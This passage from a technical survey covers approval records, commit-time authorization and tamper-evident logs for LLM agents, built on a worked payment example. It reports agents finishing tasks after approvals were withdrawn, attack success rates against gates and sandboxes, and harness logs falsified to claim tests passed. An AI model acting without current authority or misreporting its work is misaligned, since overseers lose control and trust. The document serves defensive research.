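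Both arrangements are optional, and an administrator can undo them by giving one agent both grants. L3M also accepts a model as a second party in some cases. When an agent proposes an irreversible action and no grant limits the action's reach, a model without tools reviews it. The reviewer is a smaller model by default, or the agent's own model if nobody has configured a smaller one. If the reviewer classifies the action as safe and the agent still chooses to proceed, the action runs without a person. That may suit a shell command in a test environment, but it wouldn't satisfy DUTY. Eisenach and colleagues regard the review as an extra defence and the grants as the real boundary.

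### When nobody is left to approve

A separation-of-duty rule that is too strict can leave a payment with no eligible approver. Sandhu describes a supervisor who prepares a voucher while the clerks are at lunch, which the rules allow, and then finds no other supervisor to approve it.

Suppose the company has only Dana and Omar, and each payment needs three steps: create, approve and release. Either of them may create or release a payment, but only Omar may approve one. That leaves four ways to assign the steps.

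| Create | Approve | Release | Approver differs from creator and releaser | All three differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | Omar | Dana | Yes | No |
| Dana | Omar | Omar | No | No |
| Omar | Omar | Dana | No | No |
| Omar | Omar | Omar | No | No |

If every step needs a different person, two people can never finish a payment. If the approver only has to differ from whoever does the other two steps, the only assignment that works has Dana create the payment. A monitor that checks each step against past events would let Omar create P17, because nothing forbids it, and then block every attempt to approve it.

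Workflow satisfiability is the question of whether the company can assign an authorised person to each step without breaking any rule about which steps need different people. Crampton (2005), in *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution*, proposed a monitor that checks this before each step and allows the step only if the remaining ones can still be completed. It would refuse to let Omar create P17. DUTY alone permits him to create it, so the company should add to its policy a requirement that every payment can be completed. Otherwise, the refusal counts as a false denial.

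With *n* people and *k* steps, a monitor that tries every assignment may have to check *n*ᵏ of them. Fifty people and three steps give 125,000 assignments, which can be checked quickly, but twelve steps give more than 10²⁰. *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems* (Wang and Li, 2010) showed that finding a valid assignment is hard in general but manageable when there are few steps and the rules only require that steps be done by the same person or by different people. The paper also studied whether a workflow can still finish when some people are absent. The company in the example fails that test, because no payment can go through while Omar is on leave.

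Starting another agent for Dana doesn't solve the shortage, since it adds no eligible person. Sandhu offers three remedies for a stuck voucher: cancel it and start again, have someone else redo the last step, or keep the work and change the name attached to it. If Omar has created P17, Dana could take over its creation in any of these ways. Changing only the name is the quickest but the riskiest with agents, because Prep could make the change without Dana reading the payment. The company should keep Omar's original entry in the log and require Dana to confirm the amount and account with a credential that Prep can't use.

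## Tying an approval to the action it covers

Suppose Omar, a manager, reviews P17 himself and approves it at $12,000. He had no part in creating the payment, so DUTY holds. Prep then proposes to release P17 at $12,900. If the log contains only the line "Omar approved P17", a monitor that searches for an approval of P17 will find one and allow the release. APPROVAL forbids this release because Omar approved a different amount.

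In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) argue that a log entry like this describes a past event but cannot authorise the next action. It does not identify what the reviewer saw, exactly what the approval covers, or which policy applied. They propose storing each approval as a structured record that software checks just before an irreversible action.

### What an approval record needs

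An approval record for P17 could look like this:

```
approval:        A31
approver:        Omar, signed in with his own credential
action:          release payment
content:         payment P17, amount $12,000, digest 5e1c...
conditions:      P17 still goes to account 8820; invoice 17 still open
valid until:     Tuesday, 17:00
uses allowed:    1
uses so far:     0
policy version:  8
shown to Omar:   invoice 17 and the details of P17
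```

The approver's name has to come from a sign-in that Prep cannot imitate. A missing answer should not count as consent. In the system Jing tested, an unanswered request expires as a denial, and the log records the denial without a person's name.

The content field covers what is in the release call, and the conditions cover facts outside it. If the call names only P17 and the amount, the payment system looks up the account, so someone could redirect the money without changing the call.

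The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues requires the approval and the release to fall under the same policy version. If the company started requiring two managers after Omar had approved P17, his approval would no longer be enough. The design also keeps a copy of the evidence the reviewer saw, so an auditor can later judge the decision on the information Omar had.

To keep Prep from bypassing the check, Bindschaedler and colleagues give the credential for the irreversible action only to the component that checks the record. Coding agents often lack this separation because they run shell commands that can access the user's credentials.

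### Comparing the approved content with the request

A digest is a hash of the approved content. The monitor can use it in four steps:

1. Write the payment's details in a fixed form, so that "12,000" and "12000.00" do not produce different digests.
2. Show Omar those details and store their digest with his approval.
3. When Prep proposes the release, compute a new digest from the call that is about to run.
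4. Block the call if the two digests differ.

With invented digests, the comparison for P17 is:

```
approved:  payment=P17; amount=12000.00; currency=USD  ->  5e1c...
proposed:  payment=P17; amount=12900.00; currency=USD  ->  b70a...
```

For a payment with three fields, the monitor could compare the fields directly. Digests are more useful for long content, such as a contract or a script.

The digest has to cover what will run. Jing's first version checked only a digest of the agent's stated intention, so a file that changed after approval could still run. When Jing added a check of the file's exact bytes just before execution, the system blocked 90.3% of such changes in a group of 31 test cases, up from 61.3%.

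Commercial products have had similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for faults, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product executed, for instance because the text on the screen left out some of a command's arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a later change, such as a rewritten script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common these faults are.

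Omar may also want to change a payment rather than accept or reject it. If he lowers P17 to $11,500, the system Bindschaedler and colleagues describe would store digests of the original payment, the change and the result, and would allow only the result to run.

### Using an approval once

A digest alone does not stop a second payment. If Prep releases P17 for $12,000 and then proposes the same call again, the digests match both times and $24,000 leaves the company. The monitor has to mark the approval as used in the same atomic step that lets the payment through. Otherwise two copies of the monitor could accept the same approval at once, as with the shared payment cap. In Jing's tests, making approvals single-use raised the share of repeated uses that the system blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

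Many systems turn an approval into a token that the agent presents with its call. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that accepting each token only once is not enough, because an agent that replans or receives an unclear reply may obtain a new token for the same approval. The monitor should count uses of the original approval across all tokens issued for it.

Timeouts make single-use approvals harder to enforce. If the connection drops during the release, Prep cannot tell whether the bank paid, and the approval may already count as used. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach an identifier derived from the approval record to every attempt. A payment system that supports such identifiers recognises the retry and pays only once. Without that support, someone has to find out whether the bank paid before Prep tries again.

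### Checking at the moment of release

Omar may withdraw an approval after Prep has read it but before the money moves. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which checks an action's authority at the moment its effect becomes final. A check made when Prep planned the release shows only that Prep had permission then. At the moment of release, five things must hold:

| Part | What it means for P17 |
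| --- | --- |
| Live grant | Omar has not withdrawn his approval, and it has not expired |
| Current facts | P17 still goes to account 8820 |
| Finished dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete |
| Exact request | The call releases P17 for $12,000 |
| Permitted path | Nobody has cancelled the task that Prep is working on |

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose Omar approves payment P17 to account 8820, and someone then changes the account to 4471. Lena, another manager, approves the new version but later withdraws her approval. A monitor that checks each part separately finds that Omar's approval is live and that Lena's names the current account, but no live approval covers a payment to account 4471.

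If *J* stands for a justification and *p* for one of its parts, the monitor should require

some *J* such that, for every *p*, part *p* of *J* is valid,

rather than

for every *p*, some *J* such that part *p* of *J* is valid.

The first condition still allows the payment to go ahead if Omar withdraws his approval but Lena's is complete and current. Santos-Grueiro found the mixed-approval fault only in constructed cases, so it may be rare in practice.

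The system also has to check the approval and carry out the action in one atomic step. In one experiment with 300 requests and separate approval and ticket services, rechecking the approval just before the write stopped actions whose approval had already been withdrawn, but not those whose approval was withdrawn between the recheck and the write.

When one system holds the approval and another makes the payment, it is difficult to check the approval and pay in a single atomic step. Santos-Grueiro's approval service instead issues a reservation, which permits one exact action, once, for a short time. The payment system uses up the reservation as it makes the payment. If Omar withdraws his approval after the service has issued a ten-second reservation, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. A shorter reservation leaves less time for this to happen but may expire before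 a slow system can use it.

Conditions can also be too strict. When a test policy tied approvals to the version of a whole ticket, changes to unrelated fields caused refusals. For P17, the approval should depend on the account and the amount, but not on fields such as an internal comment. In Santos-Grueiro's monitor, the check added less than a millisecond on average to a path of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler authorisation check.

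### Agents with withdrawn approvals

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. Their prompts permitted the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

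The table shows how often the agents completed a task without authority when the service did not enforce the rule.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

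Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. The first column overstates the agents' failings, because an agent without a signal could not see some of the changes. This is a reason to enforce the rule outside the agent, since even a diligent agent cannot act on a withdrawal that comes after its last check.

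A second experiment tested only withdrawn approvals. Agents had to fix software bugs and then publish the result to production, but the experiment silently revoked the production approval after they had read it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish through a service that checked only whether the code repository was in the expected state, and all 12 succeeded. The code passed its tests each time, so a measure of task success would have counted every run as a pass. In a matching set of runs with commit-time checks, all 12 attempts failed. In 11 of them, the agent instead published to a staging site it had separate approval to use, as its instructions suggested. The other two models rarely got as far as publishing.

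The design guaranteed that there would be no unauthorised actions under enforcement, because the service applied the same rule that defined an unauthorised action. Machine-checked proofs also support the design, but they assume that the approval service records its decisions accurately and that the company's policy lists every relevant fact. A policy that leaves out the account number, for example, would still allow a payment to the wrong account.

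### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

Jing built exact, single-use approvals into a larger architecture with four roles. The planner drafts an action. The gate applies fixed rules to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The executor checks the approval again before running the action, and the auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot modify the gate, the rules or the log.

The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks. Jing calculated attack success from 117 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the controls.

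| Configuration | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% |
| Full architecture with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The last step, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes entirely from the sandbox, which limits what a running command can change. The final configuration also denied 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%), though the gate wrongly denied none of them. The gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox blocked, so the company could presumably avoid many of these denials by giving both the same list of folders.

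The 7.7% comes from a behavioural model, a program that predicts what the sandbox would do. When Jing reran part of the benchmark with the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 attempts that could test it took effect, or 7.6%. The two rates match partly by luck, because the model had predicted 3.0% for those 66 attempts, and none of the successes it predicted were among the five that occurred. Better evidence that the sandbox matters comes from 88 attempts that Jing ran both with and without it. Removing the sandbox let 45 more of them through.

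Jing also tested three language models that had only an instruction to require explicit approval for dangerous operations, and they permitted 78.1% of those operations. However, Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission in the headline figures, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. The 78.1% therefore probably includes cases where a model asked for approval as instructed, and it overstates how often the models ignored the instruction. The models gave the same answer in all five runs of a case only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

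The work is a preprint by a single independent author, who tested one implementation on one Windows computer. The direction of the results is plausible, but other systems could have very different rates.

### Rejected work that continues and approved work that stalls

Approvals can fail in two directions, so Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, measure two properties:

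- Refusal safety: after a rejection, no effect that the current decision denies takes place, even if something later reverses it.
- Bounded authorization completeness: every approved action finishes within a set limit, provided it is still possible and its conditions still hold.

To check the second property, a system can keep a list of unfinished work:

pending = actions approved in the latest decision − actions completed.

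If Omar approves P17 and rejects P18, P17 stays on the list until the payment system confirms it, and P18 must never take effect.

Deng and colleagues first tested three models on 100 retail tasks each, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The agents took no rejected action in the 300 runs with a rejection, but they left 7 of the 300 approved tasks unfinished. In several of these, the agent asked again about something the user had already approved.

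The software around the model lost far more approved work. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had stored the approvals but no longer scheduled the steps that depended on them. Repairing the scheduling code let all 672 finish. In every test where a user approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of them. It carried out both when the user approved them in separate replies.

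Some rejections also had no effect. Of 59 public workflows for the automation tool n8n, 4 performed the protected action after the user chose "Reject". Three never checked the user's answer, and the fourth marked the item "Approved" in the branch meant for rejections. A reviewer who checked only that each workflow contained an approval step would have passed all four.

Conditions on an approval belong in the approval record. In another test, using the agent framework Agno, a user approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. A different payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went ahead in all four runs with each model.

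Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose problems, and the CrewAI runs repeat variations of 42 original cases. The figures therefore show which faults to test for but don't measure how often approvals fail in ordinary use.

### Approval fatigue

An exact record proves which payment Omar approved, but not that he read it. If he has to approve dozens of actions a day, he may stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

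Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this. It reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

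Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so it leaves out the false denials that Sistla and colleagues found with the same automated reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some actions that went beyond ambiguous requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and a payment above $10,000 seems to deserve human review too.

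Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people who keep approving an agent's actions may be tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than increasingly confident in the agent. A company should therefore be wary of treating a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking for approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience does not simply make people careless.

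Reusing earlier decisions could reduce the number of prompts. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on past records, reusing a decision only when the new case matched an old one on a fixed set of details. Each reuse would create a new approval record that refers to the original decision. Reuse would have avoided 0.9% of code reviews and 16.8% of translation reviews. A broader rule that skipped short, apparently low-risk translations would have avoided another 8.2%, but human reviewers had made a different decision in about 63% of those extra cases. Not every edit to a translation corrects a serious error, but this result is a reason not to skip reviews just because a case looks routine.

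Better prompts may help with the reviews that remain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that did not explain a command's effects contributed to 31. If the prompt for the changed release of P17 is "Release payment P17?", Omar might confirm it because he thinks he has already approved it. He would have a reason to stop if the prompt were "Release $12,900, which is $900 more than you approved".

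## Whether the log is complete and unaltered

A single-use approval works only if the entry that marks it as used stays in the log. If someone deletes that entry, or it never reaches the disk, the monitor may accept the same approval again. A log can fail in three ways, and each needs its own protection:

- Changed entries: Omar approved $12,000, but the entry now reads $12,900.
- Missing entries: Prep released P17 twice, but the log holds one release.
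- Wrong order: Omar withdrew his approval before the release, but the log places the withdrawal after it.

### Detecting changed entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash. For entry *e*ᵢ:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

*H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Here is a chain of three events, with hashes invented and shortened to four characters:

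| Entry | Event | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Omar approves the release of P17 for $12,000 | *H*(0000 ‖ *e*₁) = 3fa1 |
| 2 | Prep releases P17 for $12,000 | *H*(3fa1 ‖ *e*₂) = c07e |
| 3 | The bank confirms the payment | *H*(c07e ‖ *e*₃) = 91b4 |

To verify the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes. If someone has changed the amount in entry 1 to $12,900, the first hash comes out as, say, 58d2 instead of 3fa1. Replacing the stored hash with 58d2 doesn't hide the change, because the hash of entry 2 then no longer matches. Deleting entry 2 or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

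But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash after the change. Cutting off the end is even easier, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. The usual protection is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that an outside party keeps. If an auditor holds 91b4, a rewritten or shortened chain will not produce it. Entries after the last checkpoint can still be rewritten.

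The log's writer digitally signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot replace an entry with one that passes this check. But if the harness holds the key, whoever controls the harness can sign a new version of the log.

Checking one entry against a checkpoint can require a long stretch of the chain. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until a single root remains. With four entries:

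```
              root = H(ab, cd)
             /                \
      ab = H(a, b)        cd = H(c, d)
       /       \            /       \
  a = H(e1)  b = H(e2)  c = H(e3)  d = H(e4)
```

To prove that *e*₃ is in the log, the log's keeper supplies *e*₃, *d* and *ab*. The auditor computes *c*, *cd* and the root, and compares the root with the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted such trees to logs that keep growing, so that an auditor can also check that today's log extends yesterday's.

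Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels. The last column lists weaknesses that remain.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | The owner of the database may be able to lift the restriction |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the later links | Without a checkpoint, someone can recompute the links |
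| 3: signed | A third party can verify the log without relying on the original system | The holder of the key can sign a new version |

Their monitor, Aegis, reaches level 3. The scale does not cover who holds the key or whether an outside party keeps a checkpoint, so two level 3 logs can deserve very different amounts of trust.

### Why a valid log can have gaps

Hashes and signatures protect only the entries that somebody wrote. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turn this into a proof by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose a company claims that every payment its agents released in October had an approval:

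- In world 1, the agents released P21 and P22, both with approvals, and the log records both.
- In world 2, they also released P23 without an approval, and the harness left it out of the log.

The log is identical in both worlds, and so are its hashes, signatures and checkpoints. No auditor who reads only this log can give the right verdict in both, so the claim is undecidable, as it was with the log that left out the people behind P17. For the same reason, no remedy that only adds cryptography to the entries the company submits can work.

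An independently written record, such as the bank's list of payments, distinguishes the two cases. If the bank's list includes P23 and a complete, independent record of approvals has none for it, that one payment disproves the claim. Confirming the claim requires a record that would have revealed any unapproved payment.

An independent record can also reveal a gap without explaining it. In a teaching example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. To settle this, the gateway would have to record which program sent each email.

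### A test with false records

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what a harness's own hash chain can detect. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then altered the function that writes the model's replies to the log. In 14 runs the function left out a reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that every test had passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

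A second log, which the researchers kept outside the harness, exposed the false record in all 28. A proxy recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another part of the log recorded the processes that started and the files that changed. Software then compared the two logs. Anything only in the outside log was an omission, and anything only in the harness's log was a fabrication or a changed entry.

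The chain was bound to fail this test because it computed its hashes from text that was already false. Detecting the falsification with the outside log was also easy, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. A later test is more informative because the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of its 84 runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and no false additions in the 84 unaltered records.

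It also found omissions in unmodified software. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model requested several, or used an argument that SWE-agent doesn't support, the harness rejected the reply, usually without saving the reply or the rejection. The saved logs were missing 37 of the 412 calls that the model requested. Most of these had been rejected and so had no effects, but enforcing a rule about repeated attempts would require a record of them.

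Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Of three language models, the one best at telling altered records from unaltered ones flagged 49% of the records with one altered entry and 5% of the unaltered records. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

Where the outside recorder sits also matters. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the harness's log. The proxy then recorded the same false result. The other part of the outside log had stored the test program's exit code, a number that reports success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. By the same reasoning, a record of what the harness told the model about P17 cannot show whether the bank paid, because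 showing that requires a record made where the payment happens.

Whoever runs the outside log could still rewrite it. Dai and colleagues had a public service timestamp the log's latest hash. They also compared the log's record of 708 model calls with the model provider's copies, and all 708 matched. The tests covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison would work for payments or email.

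### Writing the entry before the action

To log every release, a company can put a recorder on the only path to the payment system, by giving the recorder the sole credential that the payment system accepts. The recorder handles each call the monitor allows in four steps:

1. Write a start entry with the call and a unique identifier.
2. Wait until the disk confirms that it has stored the entry.
3. Send the call to the tool.
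4. Write an end entry with the same identifier and the result.

If the recorder wrote only after the call, a crash between a payment and its log entry could leave no record of the payment. With this procedure, the crash leaves a start entry without an end entry. Nian and colleagues suggest similar markers for the phases of a run, because without them a log may not show whether a phase never happened or happened but wasn't recorded.

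| Entries for a call | What the monitor may conclude |
| --- | --- |
| No start | The call did not reach the tool, provided there is no other path and the log has lost nothing |
| Start and result | The tool returned this result |
| Start only | The call may have run fully, partly or not at all |

If the log records the start of a call but no result, the monitor should assume whichever outcome blocks more. A payment should count toward the spending cap and its approval should count as used, as after a timeout. If the call was a read of the bank file, the monitor should assume the agent has read the file when checking the agent's outside email. But a read with no recorded result shouldn't satisfy a rule that requires a completed read of the bank file before a payment. For a payment, the recorder can then use the identifier to look up the outcome in the payment system and complete the entry.

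If the recorder cannot write the start entry, the monitor should block the call, because every later decision would otherwise be made without a record of the action. Jing ran 32 tests with deliberate faults, including an unwritable log, and reports that the system failed closed (refused to act) in 87.5% of them. That rate covers all the faults, so it doesn't show how well the system handled the log failure.

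If the monitor blocks tool calls when it cannot write to the log, a full disk stops every agent, and an agent that can fill the disk can stop the others. The log should therefore have its own storage. If logging fails after a tool has run, the monitor can no longer block that call. The log still has the call's start entry but not its result, and the monitor should hold back any call that depends on that result.

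### Lost writes and slow queries

A log can also lose entries without a crash or an attacker. Jing's system initially let several processes write to one file at once. In tests, this silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Some surviving lines held only part of a record, and the software skipped malformed lines when it read the file. The log was complete when only one process wrote at a time, so an ordinary test would have missed the fault.

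A hash chain might not have revealed the loss. If an entry never reaches the file, the next writer may link its entry to the last entry that did. Numbering entries consecutively helps if the recorder assigns each number before writing the entry, because a jump from 16 to 18 then shows that entry 17 is missing.

Jing fixed the fault by making each process lock the file, write the whole record at once and wait for the disk to store it. No records were lost in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. That slowdown seems acceptable for payments, because Jing's system checks this log to see whether an approval has been used, and a lost entry could allow the same approval to be used again.

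Queries also slowed as the log grew, because the system searched the whole file for each record. The table gives the time per query on a 50,000-line log, before and after Jing changed the search to start from the newest entry.

| Record sought | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest | 163.83 ms | 0.83 ms |
| Oldest | 676 ms | 228 ms |

Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two. Most queries concern recent approvals, so the change fixes the problem for most queries. An attacker could still slow the monitor by repeatedly presenting very old approvals. An index, which stores each record's position in the file, would avoid the search. The flags, counters and sets that monitors keep for individual rules also avoid it, although the monitor may need the full log to rebuild them after a crash.

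### Order among concurrent agents

A hash chain preserves the order in which the recorder stored entries, which can differ from the order in which events happened. If the network delays the record of Prep's handover, Check's approval may enter the log first, and the chain will preserve that wrong order.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that does not depend on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if one of these holds:

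- The same process performed both, *a* first.
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
- There is an event *c* with *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the two events are concurrent. In the invoice run, Prep created P17 before sending the handover, and Check proposed the approval after receiving it. The creation therefore happened before the proposal, even if Check's clock is slow. FORGE's event graph orders events the same way.

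The log can record this order with numbers. Each process keeps a counter, raises it by one at every event and attaches it to every message. A process that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the one in the message. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that *a* → *b*, because concurrent events can also have different numbers.

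Suppose Omar withdraws his approval on his phone while Prep releases P17 from a server, and no message connects the two events. They are concurrent, so Lamport's relation does not show whether the release came too late. Checking the approval and paying in one atomic step solves this by putting the two requests in a definite order.

When Prep and Check have separate logs, the handover message can link them. Prep's recorder attaches its latest hash to the message, and Check's recorder stores that hash in its own chain. An auditor can then show, without comparing clocks, that Prep's entries up to that hash existed before Check's later entries.

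### A log kept by attested software

An outside auditor may distrust the company that runs the agents, and a cloud provider may control the machines. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that is designed to make the log trustworthy even if the cloud provider is hostile. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and protects from the provider's software.

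The agents have no direct network access. A separate component, the orchestrator, receives every tool call and every message between agents, checks it against the policy and logs the decision. The design uses hardware privilege levels to keep agents out of the orchestrator's memory.

Omega has to store its data on disks that the provider controls. Its storage layer encrypts each entry in a way that reveals changes, and adds a number from a trusted counter that only goes up. If the provider replaces the stored log with yesterday's copy, the numbers won't match the counter. An ordinary chain check would miss the replacement because the old copy is still a valid chain.

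The user also needs evidence that the genuine orchestrator wrote the log. Omega provides this through attestation, in which the processor signs a report containing hashes of the software the machine loaded, and the user compares them with the expected hashes. When a task ends, Omega returns the result with the relevant part of the log and another report covering the agent, model, policy, input and output. Attestation and the agents' lack of direct network access could together give an auditor the independent writer that the two-worlds argument requires, even though the log comes from the same machine as the agents.

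The auditor must still trust the makers of the processor and graphics chip, and trust that Omega's own software has no serious faults. A matching hash identifies the program that ran but doesn't show that it is correct. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing, and denial of service. An outside tool can also return a false result, which Omega would log as returned.

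The evidence for Omega's complete design is limited. A machine-checked proof covers the attestation protocol. However, the prototype lacked the hardware separation between agents and orchestrator, and the researchers evaluated it without the trusted boot process that measures the software. Agents took 36% longer per turn on average than in ordinary containers. Omega groups log entries before storing them, which saves time when many agents run at once. Entries still in memory could be lost if the provider stops the machine, so a payment system would need to store the start entry before releasing the money.

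## How much detail the log needs

A log can be complete and unaltered but still lack the detail needed to apply a rule. Recording more detail takes time and storage space, and it puts another copy of confidential data in the log. A company therefore needs a way to tell how much detail is enough for its rules.

### Different histories with the same log

Let *P*(*h*) be the log that a history *h* produces. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, call such a function a mask. A mask can erase an event, as when a script reads the bank file but the log contains only a shell command. It can also merge events, as when a log without amounts has the same entry for approvals of $12,000 and $12,900.

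The log is too coarse for a policy if there are two histories *h* and *h*′, both permitted so far, and a candidate action *c* such that:

- *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*′),
- the policy permits *c* after *h*, and
- the policy forbids *c* after *h*′.

A monitor that works from the log computes *d*(*P*(*h*), *c*). The two logs are identical, so the monitor returns the same verdict after *h* and *h*′. If it allows *c*, it misses a violation after *h*′, and if it blocks *c*, it wrongly denies the action after *h*. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the monitor never receives the information that distinguishes the two histories. Checking each call on its own fails for the same reason, because it is equivalent to working from an empty log. A log that lacks a required field fails in the same way.

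Conversely, if no such pair exists, the log is detailed enough. The monitor can apply the policy to any permitted history that fits the log, because the verdict is the same for all of them.

The test comes from supervisory control, a branch of engineering in which a supervisor steers a machine by disabling some of its events. Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, worked out when a supervisor that observes only some of the events can enforce a policy. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, restate the result using the term "lookalike" for histories the supervisor cannot tell apart. A supervisor can exactly enforce a policy if and only if the policy is controllable and observable. A policy is controllable, roughly, if every violation ends with an event the supervisor can disable, which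 Basin and colleagues also require. It is observable if no two lookalike histories need different verdicts.

Software can run this test when the rule and the system are both finite automata. According to a course handout by Schmidt, the work grows with |*Y*|² × |*X*|, where |*Y*| is the number of states in the rule and |*X*| the number in the system. The two-state rule about the bank file and a system with 1,000 states give about 4,000 combinations.

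### When a policy fails the test

If the log is too coarse and can't be improved, the company has to settle for a stricter policy. Ramadge and Wonham point out that there may be no single best one. Suppose the monitor can switch off access to the bank file in advance, but gets no record when an agent reads it. The company can then forbid the file and allow outside email, or allow the file and forbid outside email. The monitor can enforce either policy, but not one that allows everything allowed by at least one of them, because it would have to block email only after a read, which the log doesn't record.

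In another of their examples, two vehicles share a one-way track with four sections and must never occupy the same section, but the detectors miss one of the moves between sections. The supervisor therefore holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section, even though the track just ahead is already free. The missing record causes these false denials. Cai and colleagues later developed a method that generally permits more, partly because it may disable events that the supervisor cannot observe. A sandbox does something similar when it switches off the network without recording who tries to use it.

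### Adding detail to the invoice run

The table applies the test to the invoice run. Every log in it records the order of the calls, the agent that made each one and whether the call ran. Arguments include the values that tools return, such as the number P17. The cases are:

- FLOW: two emails that give the vendor the same payment date, which Prep took from the invoice in one history and from the bank file in the other.
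- DUTY: step 6, in which Check proposes to approve P17 with Dana's token.
- APPROVAL: step 8, in which Prep proposes to release $12,900 after Omar has approved $12,000.

For each log, the table assumes the rule that an engineer would probably write with the information available.

| The log contains | FLOW | DUTY | APPROVAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool names only | False denial: the monitor blocks all email after any file read | Missed violation: it compares only agent names | Missed violation: it accepts any earlier approval |
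| Arguments as well | False denial: it blocks all outside email after the bank file | Missed violation: it compares only agent names | Exact |
| The persons behind agents as well | False denial: it blocks all outside email after the bank file | Exact | Exact |
| Dependencies by value as well | Exact | Exact | Exact |

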